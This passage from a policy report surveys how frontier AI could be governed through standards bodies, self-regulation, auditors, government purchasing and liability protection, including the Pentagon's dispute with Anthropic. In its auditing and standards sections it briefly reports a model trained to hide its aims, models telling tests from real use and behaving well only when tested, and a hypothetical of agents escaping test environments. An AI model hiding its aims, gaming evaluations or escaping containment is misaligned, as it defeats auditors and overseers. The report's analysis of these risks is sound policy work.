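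The Commission's research centre had found that existing international standards mostly addressed risks to the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and rights, so part of the work was new. The committee's membership probably matters as well. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members in early 2025 and found that 55 percent came from companies or consultancies. Few charities can pay an employee to attend meetings for years, as big companies can.

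Timothy Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) gives better evidence on what slows such work. It examines the Internet Engineering Task Force, a volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical rules by rough consensus. Between 1993 and 2003, as commercial interest in the internet grew fast, the body took longer and longer to finish a standard. Simcoe measured commercial interest by the share of participants with company email addresses, and groups with a larger share took longer to agree on standards. The link was much weaker for informational documents, which went through a similar process but bound nobody, so harder technology or overworked volunteers are unlikely to explain the whole delay. People argued for longer when the outcome could favour one company's products.

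In October 2026 the Commission proposed remedies that include clearer deadlines, use of outside specifications, free access to finished standards and a stronger duty to involve small firms and civil society, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The Commission could also fall back on "common specifications", requirements that it adopts itself. It expects to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. Even at that speed, a standard requested when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would not be ready until late 2026. Parliament and the member states still have to agree, and wider participation may slow the committees down.

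A shorter timetable also makes it harder for outsiders to follow the work. On November 27, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked for more openness in the process, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

None of these standards covers frontier models. European Parliament Research notes that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose AI. Developers instead have the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted between September 2024 and July 2025 with comments from about a thousand participants. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to makers of the most powerful models, who promise to assess severe risks, protect their models and generally bring in outside evaluators.

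A company that signs the code gets a clear way to show that it complies with the AI Act, and the Commission can take its commitments into account when setting a fine. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code does not create a presumption of compliance, so the Commission can still find that a company followed the code and broke the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must justify its own methods.

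The experts wrote the text, so no company could block it by withholding its vote. They finished in about ten months, two months late. Companies that disliked the result could decline to sign, which limited how much the experts could demand.

### Industry bodies that worked, and why

Between 1898 and 1903, about 1,900 boiler explosions killed more than 1,200 people in the United States. After an explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, the state wrote its own rules, and manufacturers worried that they might face different requirements in every state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers formed a committee in 1911 and published a national code in 1915. States then adopted the code, and insurers sent inspectors to enforce it on the boilers they covered.

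Explosions became rare over the following decades even as steam pressures rose. This comparison can't separate the code's effect from the effects of better steel, insurers' inspections and the spread of electric motors. The code's drafters did, however, have a clear physical test of whether a boiler could hold a given pressure, and when one failed, investigators could examine the pieces.

In 1971 a manufacturer of boiler safety devices abused the same code through an employee on the ASME committee that interpreted it. The employee helped arrange an official letter implying that a competitor's product was unsafe, and his company's salesmen showed it to customers. The competitor, Hydrolevel, sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME itself liable under antitrust law. An industry body therefore has a legal as well as a moral reason to keep rivals from judging each other's products.

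American nuclear operators went further than writing a code after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 frightened the industry. By December, the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of engineers from other plants to inspect each plant and gives the plant a confidential grade. INPO's leaders reported the grades to a meeting of the companies' chief executives, so a weak performer was embarrassed in front of its peers. The industry's insurer also considered the grades when it set premiums.

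Automatic emergency shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per plant in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. Government regulators also tightened their rules after the accident, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to INPO.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explained why the pressure worked. Every company believed that another accident anywhere could close all the plants. Most utilities were regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by telling each other about their mistakes. INPO also had a regulator behind it. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty, and industry pressure then helped push out the company's top managers.

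AI developers fear, to some degree, being punished for each other's failures. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face led to inquiries and demands that affected OpenAI's rivals too. But developers compete for the same customers, engineers and investors, and a frank account of a failure could help a rival win a contract. A developer may also expect to profit from a competitor's accident by gaining customers.

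### The proposal for a self-regulatory organisation

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a frontier AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and become a condition of release in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Within days, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input.

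The idea survived the September accord. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the president's AI task force, may let the industry set up such a body for safety and security standards. Clayton knows the model well from supervising FINRA as SEC chairman.

FINRA's power comes mainly from statute. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, the SEC approves FINRA's rules, and FINRA can fine members or expel them from the business. A voluntary AI body would have none of this, and a developer that disliked its findings could leave.

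Its record is mixed even with those powers. FINRA and its predecessor, which Bernard Madoff had helped to govern, examined his brokerage firm without discovering that he was running the largest known investment fraud. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, concludes from the financial record that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

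The Council on Foreign Relations article, which former AI officials of the NSA and NIST helped to write, is more hopeful but proposes separate funding sources. Industry would pay only for shared testing tools, and neutral funders would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Foundations could provide the neutral money, but if a government provided it, that would be a fiscal lever, though a small one. The article also warns that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for foreign spies, a problem FINRA never had.

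### The antitrust concern

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If several developers agreed to delay their next models, a court could treat that like an agreement between oil companies to pump less. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for an exemption so that rivals could slow down together. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies seek both new regulations and an exemption. He called this his personal view, and worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the established ones cooperate. By October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

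Developers can do a good deal without an antitrust exemption, the lawyer Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Under a 2004 law, US courts weigh the benefits and harms of a standards body's work before condemning it. The law also spares a body that has notified the government from the usual tripled damages, but that protection doesn't cover the companies that take part.

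In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needed special treatment. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One suggested that a standards body could work within existing law. Another said many industry groups had restricted competition "under color of safety justifications". The Justice Department can already issue business review letters, in which it tells a group whether it would oppose a planned arrangement.

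Companies run much less antitrust risk when they agree on how to test a model than when they agree on when to release one. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that a society of engineers could not justify its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices led to unsafe buildings. If a government wants the whole industry to slow down, it would do better to order this by statute, or to have an agency approve the rules, than to let companies set the pace among themselves. Agency approval does not guarantee that the rules will serve the public, though. New York Stock Exchange members charged fixed minimum commissions under SEC oversight until 1975.

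### Private auditors and what they can see

Someone has to check whether developers comply with a standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed that private auditors do this with deep access to confidential company information. Miles Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI, and several of his co-authors belong to organisations that test AI models, so they know what access auditors lack but could also gain from auditing work. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and auditors rely less on the company's word at each higher level.

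| Level | What the auditor can judge | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Baseline for all frontier AI; the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential access and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
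| AAL-4 | Whether the company has deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Auditors would see a model's internal workings, training process, use of computing power and governance records, and could interview staff. For the most sensitive material, a few team members might read documents on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, since an update can make a report misleading within days.

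A 2025 experiment at Anthropic suggests that auditors find more when they have more access to a model. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions as an ordinary customer does, failed. The experiment covered only one model and four teams, but an auditor with no more access than a customer should probably not certify a model's aims.

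The evidence on who should pay auditors is stronger. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 that covered 473 plants there. For half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of the readings. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded a limit on airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 percent. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, and the plants reduced their pollution.

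The Gujarat experiment changed how auditors were paid, how they were assigned and how their work was checked all at once, so the effect of each change is unknown. Still, the accord has the same weaknesses as the system that failed there, because each developer chooses and pays its own auditor and nobody rechecks the work. The government could fix this without spending anything by collecting fees from developers and assigning auditors from an approved list, but it would need a statute to make developers pay.

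Brundage and colleagues also recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that has overseen company auditors since 2002. Before then, accounting firms reviewed each other. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review a month after the bankruptcy of Enron, whose accounts Andersen had approved. The proposed body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

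### Which AI standards are ready

The AES encryption contest and the boiler code both used tests that a sceptic could repeat. The committees Simcoe studied slowed down when companies with competing products had to agree, whereas NIST could settle the AES contest by choosing a winner. Nuclear operators, like boiler insurers, stood to lose from a failure. Gujarat's auditors reported more honestly once their income no longer depended on the factories they audited. Standards therefore seem to be set faster when a neutral body can decide, and to be more rigorous when the tests are repeatable and run by people who gain nothing from a pass.

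NIST can publish AI safety guidance quickly, but it can't make anyone follow it. The weakness of existing tests is a larger obstacle. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article, models soon become too capable for the standard tests, results come without stated margins of error, and certificates go out of date as systems change. In a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, leading models could also tell test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people could. A model that behaves well only when tested would pass, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars met American emissions limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road.

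Standards are much harder to write for some subjects than for others. Those for isolating test environments, protecting model weights, keeping logs and scoring incidents can borrow from cybersecurity. An outsider can try to break out of a test environment or steal a dummy file, with a clear result. NIST could turn the October practices into precise requirements within months, starting with the severity scale they lack.

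Tests for dangerous knowledge are less mature. Examiners can count correct answers about pathogens, but they can't easily tell how much those answers would help an attacker, who also needs equipment and skill. A government could improve these tests with a contest like the one for AES. Developers and universities would submit test methods, rivals would try to train models that pass the tests while retaining the dangerous ability, and NIST would select the methods that withstood these attempts. AES entrants competed without prize money, mostly for prestige. Some of the test questions would have to stay secret, so outside critics could check the winning methods but not every question.

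Tests for a model's hidden aims are the least ready for a pass mark. If a standard set one too early, a company that passed a weak test could point to it in court, and everyone else might stop looking for a better one. Officials can instead specify which records, model internals and staff an auditor must be able to reach, and for how long. They can also make every AI standard expire after about a year, so that a regulator or court would stop giving it weight unless NIST had tested it against current models.

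## Putting conditions on government purchases

An agency can hold a supplier to a safety standard that no law requires, because it can refuse to buy anything that falls short. If the company makes one product for all its customers, private buyers get the improvement too, and competitors may copy it to bid next time. But strict requirements may also reduce the number of bidders and raise the price.

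Federal contracts make up only a small share of a frontier developer's sales, so the threat of losing one has limited influence. A government can have more influence as an early buyer, whose order pays for the first production run, or as an expert buyer, whose tests other customers trust.

### Writing a condition that holds

The seller must be able to prove that it meets the requirement, for example by showing that an outside team spent two weeks trying to steal a dummy weights file and failed. The agency can repeat the test.

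Officials then decide where to put the requirement. A minimum standard in the tender excludes every bidder that fails it, which is risky when only a few companies make the product. Extra points for meeting the standard keep the other bidders in the competition, but a bidder that doesn't meet it can still win on price. A clause in the contract governs what the supplier does after it wins, so it suits continuing duties such as reporting incidents. Brundage and colleagues want agencies to require frontier AI audits when they buy, with the strictest terms for fields such as health and defence. They also want agencies to require developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

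The False Claims Act sets an unusually strong penalty for cheating on US government contracts. A company that knowingly bills the government while hiding a breach of an important term can owe three times the government's loss, plus fines. An employee who sues on the government's behalf can keep up to 30 percent of the money recovered. This gives an engineer who knows that her employer skipped a promised test a financial reason to report it, which the state AI laws do not.

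Some agency will always have an urgent need for a product that fails the standard. A named senior official should grant any waiver in writing and for a fixed period. If waivers are easy to get, suppliers learn that they can ignore the standard.

A company can also satisfy the agency with a separate government version and leave everyone else's product unchanged. Officials can prevent this by attaching the condition to the company instead of the product. For example, a contract could require a developer to report a break-in by any of its models, including those the agency doesn't use.

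American presidents took this approach to employment. From 1965 until President Trump revoked the order in 2025, large federal contractors had to take active steps against discrimination across their workforce. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Conrad Miller, 2017) compared workplaces that came under the rule at different times. Within five years, the Black share of employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and it kept rising after a workplace stopped being a contractor. However, company-wide conditions are easier to challenge in court. When President Biden required contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19 in 2021, several appeals courts refused to let him enforce the rule because they doubted that his purchasing powers allowed it.

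### Purchases that changed the market

In 1964 Congress told the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to set safety standards for government cars. The GSA published 17 of them in 1965, including padded dashboards, steering columns that absorb impact and a backup braking system. Although the government bought well under 1 percent of the cars sold in America, manufacturers put many of the features on all their cars because a second production line for so few vehicles would have cost more. After Congress passed a general safety law in 1966, officials based much of the first national code, which took effect in 1968, on the GSA's list.

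Carmakers faced other pressures besides government purchasing. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in late 1965, and the Senate held angry hearings the next year, so manufacturers had good reason to expect regulation. The GSA's clearest contribution was a set of written requirements that engineers had already worked through by the time Congress wanted to act quickly.

Twenty years later the GSA ordered 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags, for delivery in 1985. Carmakers had resisted airbags for over a decade, arguing in part that they were costly and unproven. The order gave Ford a guaranteed sale and put airbags into daily use, which probably helped to show that they worked. But a 1984 federal rule had already told manufacturers to start fitting automatic crash protection, either airbags or self-fastening belts, and front airbags reached every car because Congress made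 them compulsory in a 1991 law.

Energy Star computers spread with much less compulsion. In 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency began offering manufacturers a label for computers that went into a low-power sleep mode when idle. In April 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered agencies to start buying only qualifying computers, monitors and printers within six months. Agency heads could make exceptions case by case if no qualifying machine met their needs or if those that did cost much more. By the late 1990s most new personal computers qualified.

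Sleep mode was cheap, laptop makers had already developed the necessary parts, and nobody had a reason to build a wasteful version for private customers. But the evidence is a before-and-after comparison, and manufacturers had started joining the programme before Clinton's order. The energy savings also fell short of what the label implied. The government had specified the feature, but when researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory surveyed offices at night about a decade later, very few of the desktop computers left on had gone to sleep.

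The best evidence that government purchases influence private ones comes from buildings. Some California cities required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private standard for green construction. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) compared these cities with similar ones that had no such rule. In the cities with rules, private developers used the standard more, although the rules didn't apply to them, and more local architects and builders trained in it. Greener cities may have been more likely to adopt a rule, so the researchers used several methods to allow for that.

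Simcoe and Toffel suggest that building developers had been waiting for trained architects, while architects were waiting for customers before they trained. The city's order gave the architects a reason to train. AI auditing may have a similar problem, since few firms will train auditors until someone is sure to hire them. A federal audit requirement could provide that first demand, and private customers could then use the same auditors.

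### Requirements that the market ignored

The US government once tried to use its purchases to set the technical rules for computer networks. From August 1990, a federal standard called GOSIP required agencies to include an international set of rules, OSI, in new network purchases. But universities and researchers already used a rival set, TCP/IP, which worked well and came free with many computers. Suppliers built OSI products to qualify for contracts, and agencies bought them or obtained waivers, but often kept using TCP/IP. The government dropped the requirement in 1995, and the internet now runs on TCP/IP.

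A network is useful because other people are on it, so an agency that switched to OSI would have cut itself off from the people it wanted to reach. Cars and computers didn't have this problem. A padded dashboard, for example, works whether or not other drivers have one.

The "Orange Book", a 1983 Pentagon document that set out grades of computer security, failed mainly because testing took too long. A centre at the NSA tested products against the grades without charge, and federal policy called for most shared government systems to reach a grade called C2 by 1992. Products often went out of date while waiting for a rating. Microsoft began selling Windows NT 4.0 in 1996 and received its C2 rating in December 1999, about two months before its successor, Windows 2000, went on sale. Agencies bought unrated systems in the meantime. Companies also doubted that enough customers would pay for the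 highest grades. Digital Equipment Corporation designed a system for the top grade and cancelled it in 1990.

Frontier AI developers now replace models within months, so a three-year evaluation would finish after the model it tested had been replaced. An agency can avoid this problem by evaluating practices that change slowly, such as how a company protects its model weights, and running only a short set of tests on each new model.

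The federal government has also repeatedly set deadlines for agencies to adopt IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. In 2005 the White House budget office, OMB, gave agencies until June 2008 to make their main networks able to carry it. Many met the deadline by sending test traffic and then carried on as before. In 2010 OMB set new deadlines for public websites and internal networks, and in 2020 it asked for 80 percent of connected federal equipment to run on IPv6 alone by late 2025. Also in 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that the Defense Department had abandoned at least two earlier attempts because of security worries and, in one case, a lack of trained staff.

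Roughly half of Google's users connect through IPv6, largely because mobile phone companies ran short of addresses under the older standard, IPv4. The government agencies had no such shortage and faced no penalty for missing a deadline.

### What governments now ask of AI suppliers

The main American terms concern political bias. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models, the kind behind chatbots, that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a supplier breaks these terms and fails to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

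There is no agreed test for neutrality, so suppliers and agencies would both struggle to establish whether a model is neutral. The order partly avoids this problem by letting companies comply through disclosure, for example by sharing the standing instructions they give a model. OMB's December 2025 guidance calls for documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and limits, along with a way for users to report bad answers, all of which agencies can check. None of these measures addresses whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

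Under an April 2025 OMB memo, agencies must stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. The GSA has since written a standard AI clause for its contracts. The first draft, from March 2026, would have barred foreign AI and given the government a licence to use a system for "any lawful" purpose. The agency revised it after complaints, but *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected in August to the neutrality principles and to a possible ban on open-source AI.

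The GSA issued the final clause around the start of October as a "deviation", a change to its buying rules that it can use before formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The clause took effect on October 19 and included some of the changes industry groups had wanted (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026). Some who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

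In March 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom told state officials to develop certifications in which AI suppliers explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. He also told them to make their own assessment when the federal government labels a company a supply-chain risk. The European Commission publishes optional model contract clauses for public bodies that buy AI. For high-risk systems, the clauses cover risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

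### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, uses its contracts to remove limits on AI. Its dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented example of what happens when a developer refuses. Much of the documentation comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

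American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. Anthropic later made them a separate version, Claude Gov, with looser rules than ordinary customers get. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but had to agree not to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that choose and kill targets without human involvement. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of stopping prohibited uses.

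In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on unsupervised killing and on surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

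The department argued that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how to fight. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, recalled Anthropic suggesting that the military could call for permission when it needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Before the department acted, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

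On February 24 Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. It included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked staff memo. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think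 we are very close here".

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under one of the laws must go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchases | Supply-chain security law of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails |
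| Early ruling | March 26: judge suspended the ban | April 8: court refused to suspend the designation |
| Final ruling | August 27: unlawful, and retaliation for speech | September 25: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Early December 2026 | Designation set aside | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The department had praised the company for two years while the same limits were in force, and nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. Three days after Hegseth announced the label, Michael wrote the four-page memo justifying it, in which he complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all business with the company, and that Anthropic should have had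 a chance to respond first. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check". The ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

The Washington judges reached the opposite conclusion about the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without suffering for it. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when he rejected the contract term. But Amodei's refusal was also a public statement, so the timing can't show whether the government was responding to the statement or to the failed negotiation, both of which came a day before it acted.

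The judges also disagreed about whether an honest supplier can be a risk. Anthropic has no way to switch off or alter a model that the military already runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't keep using old ones forever. The majority held that the question under the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the other law, which has a narrower definition. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges also cited occasions when Claude had declined government users' requests. Lin had looked at one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using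 the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had fixed the problem.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law targets sabotage and deception and does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a narrower threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full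 court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Whether the pressure changed anything

The government's purchasing power did influence Anthropic. To win classified work, the company went through 18 months of government vetting, and its cloud service earned the highest federal security certifications for unclassified data. Outsiders could check these requirements, and the company had reason to meet them. It also dropped most of its usage limits during ordinary negotiation, before anyone threatened it. The threats did not make it drop the last two, which it regarded as part of its reason for existing.

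Little of this reached private customers, because Anthropic already made a separate government model, so a looser rule for the Pentagon didn't loosen the rules for everyone else. A stricter safety condition on that model would also do little for private customers, which is a good reason to attach such conditions to the company rather than the model.

The government could also punish the company for having limits, though less completely than Hegseth wanted. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the label, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The government argued in court that Anthropic needed no further protection, partly because its valuation had risen, but Lin credited her own March order, which had suspended much of the ban. Agencies also still wanted the technology.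 According to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA, part of Hegseth's department, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April.

The effect on other developers may be larger. Every developer trains new versions of its models, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. If the appeals ruling stands, a secretary could apply the same reasoning to any supplier that insists on a limit. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. Contractors' trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Nobody has measured whether other developers have given up limits because of the dispute, and if a company quietly decided not to propose one, there would be no record of it.

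Anthropic's lawyer said at the appeals hearing in May that a government unhappy with a model can just not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Congress could make that the rule by amending the 2018 law so that a company that openly refuses a contract term loses only that contract. To exclude the company from other suppliers' work, officials would need written evidence of a technical danger and, except in a real emergency, would have to let the company respond to it first. The department could still insist on "any lawful use" and buy from a company that agrees.

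Congress would also have to act for safety conditions to last. President Biden's budget office issued detailed rules for buying AI in October 2024, and Trump's replaced them six months later. A developer has little reason to redesign its product for a condition that may disappear before the contract ends.

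## Offering protection from liability

A condition in a contract binds only the developers that want the contract. Lawsuits threaten all developers, so protection from liability is valuable to every one of them, and a legislature can offer it without spending money. Under a safe harbor, a developer that meets certain conditions owes less, or nothing, for some kinds of harm. Injured people lose compensation as a result, so the conditions have to prevent enough injuries to justify that loss.

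### How liability steers a developer

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide who should pay for a barge that had broken loose and sunk in New York harbour. Under the formula he used, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would have prevented, and L is the loss.

Suppose a developer's agents have a 5 percent chance each year of escaping and doing $2 billion of damage to other companies. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A better-sealed test environment and constant monitoring would cost $40 million a year and cut the chance to 1 percent, reducing the expected harm to $20 million. The precautions are worth buying, because $40 million prevents $80 million of expected harm. But a company that cares only about money won't buy them unless it expects to pay for enough of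 the damage.

Victims usually recover only part of their losses. Some can't show which model harmed them, some can't afford a lawyer, and some suffer losses the law doesn't cover. The table gives yearly amounts in millions of dollars, assuming victims recover 45 percent of their losses on average.

| Rule | Company's cost without precautions | Company's cost with precautions | Company's choice | Loss left with victims |
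|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims recover everything | 100 | 60 | Takes precautions | 0 |
| Victims recover 45 percent | 45 | 49 | Skips them | 55 |
| 45 percent, but a shield for taking the precautions | 45 | 40 | Takes precautions | 20 |
| 45 percent, but a shield for publishing a $1 million policy | 1 | 41 | Publishes, skips them | 100 |
| Full immunity | 0 | 40 | Skips them | 100 |

Where lawsuits work badly, protecting developers from liability can leave even potential victims better off if developers must take expensive, checkable precautions to qualify, because fewer accidents happen. If a cheap document is enough to qualify, potential victims are worse off than if developers had no protection.

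Even a good condition for liability protection gives the company no reason to do more than the condition requires. If spending another $5 million would halve the remaining risk and avoid $10 million in expected damages, a company that had to pay for all the harm would spend the money, but a shielded company would not.

The table assumes strict liability, meaning that the company pays whether or not it was careful. Under negligence, a careful company should owe nothing even without a shield. A shield still has some value there, because the company learns in advance which precautions count instead of waiting for a jury to decide after the accident.

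Some evidence from hospitals suggests that weaker liability lowers the quality of care. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared hospitals in five American states that capped damages for medical malpractice with hospitals in states without caps. Preventable complications gradually became more common after the caps were introduced. A liability shield can also keep evidence hidden, because fewer cases reach the stage at which a company must hand over its documents, as the tobacco companies eventually had to.

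### Five forms of protection

Legislators and prosecutors have offered protection in five main forms, and a single law can combine several of them.

| Form | What the company gets | Earlier example | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | No liability for one type of harm | Websites, for what users post | The company ignores repeated complaints |
| Defence for meeting a standard | An argument that defeats or weakens a claim | Ohio's data breach law | Companies that meet the standard have as many accidents as the rest |
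| Cap with compulsory insurance | A maximum bill, with money set aside to pay it | Nuclear power | The cap falls far below the plausible damage |
| Immunity for reporting | No penalty for an event it reports | Aviation's confidential reports | Trivial reports pour in while serious events surface elsewhere |
| Credit from prosecutors | A lighter charge, or none | Leniency for price-fixers | Companies confess only once investigators arrive |

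### Immunity with and without conditions

In 1996 Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, requires almost nothing from websites in return. It let small companies host users' posts without checking each one, and sites for reviews, videos and discussion developed under its protection.

Section 230 also removed a reason for online platforms to respond to complaints. Matthew Herrick sued the dating app Grindr after a former boyfriend used fake profiles to send more than a thousand men to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick said that he and others had complained to Grindr about 100 times. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred nearly all his claims.

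In 1998 Congress protected websites from copyright claims over material their users post, on the condition that they promptly remove infringing material when the owner notifies them. Large sites now process enormous numbers of these requests, and they remove too much. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a sample from more than 100 million requests, most of them automated, and found that nearly 30 percent were of questionable validity. The condition did get companies to act, but they had little reason to care whether a request was valid, so they removed material to keep their protection.

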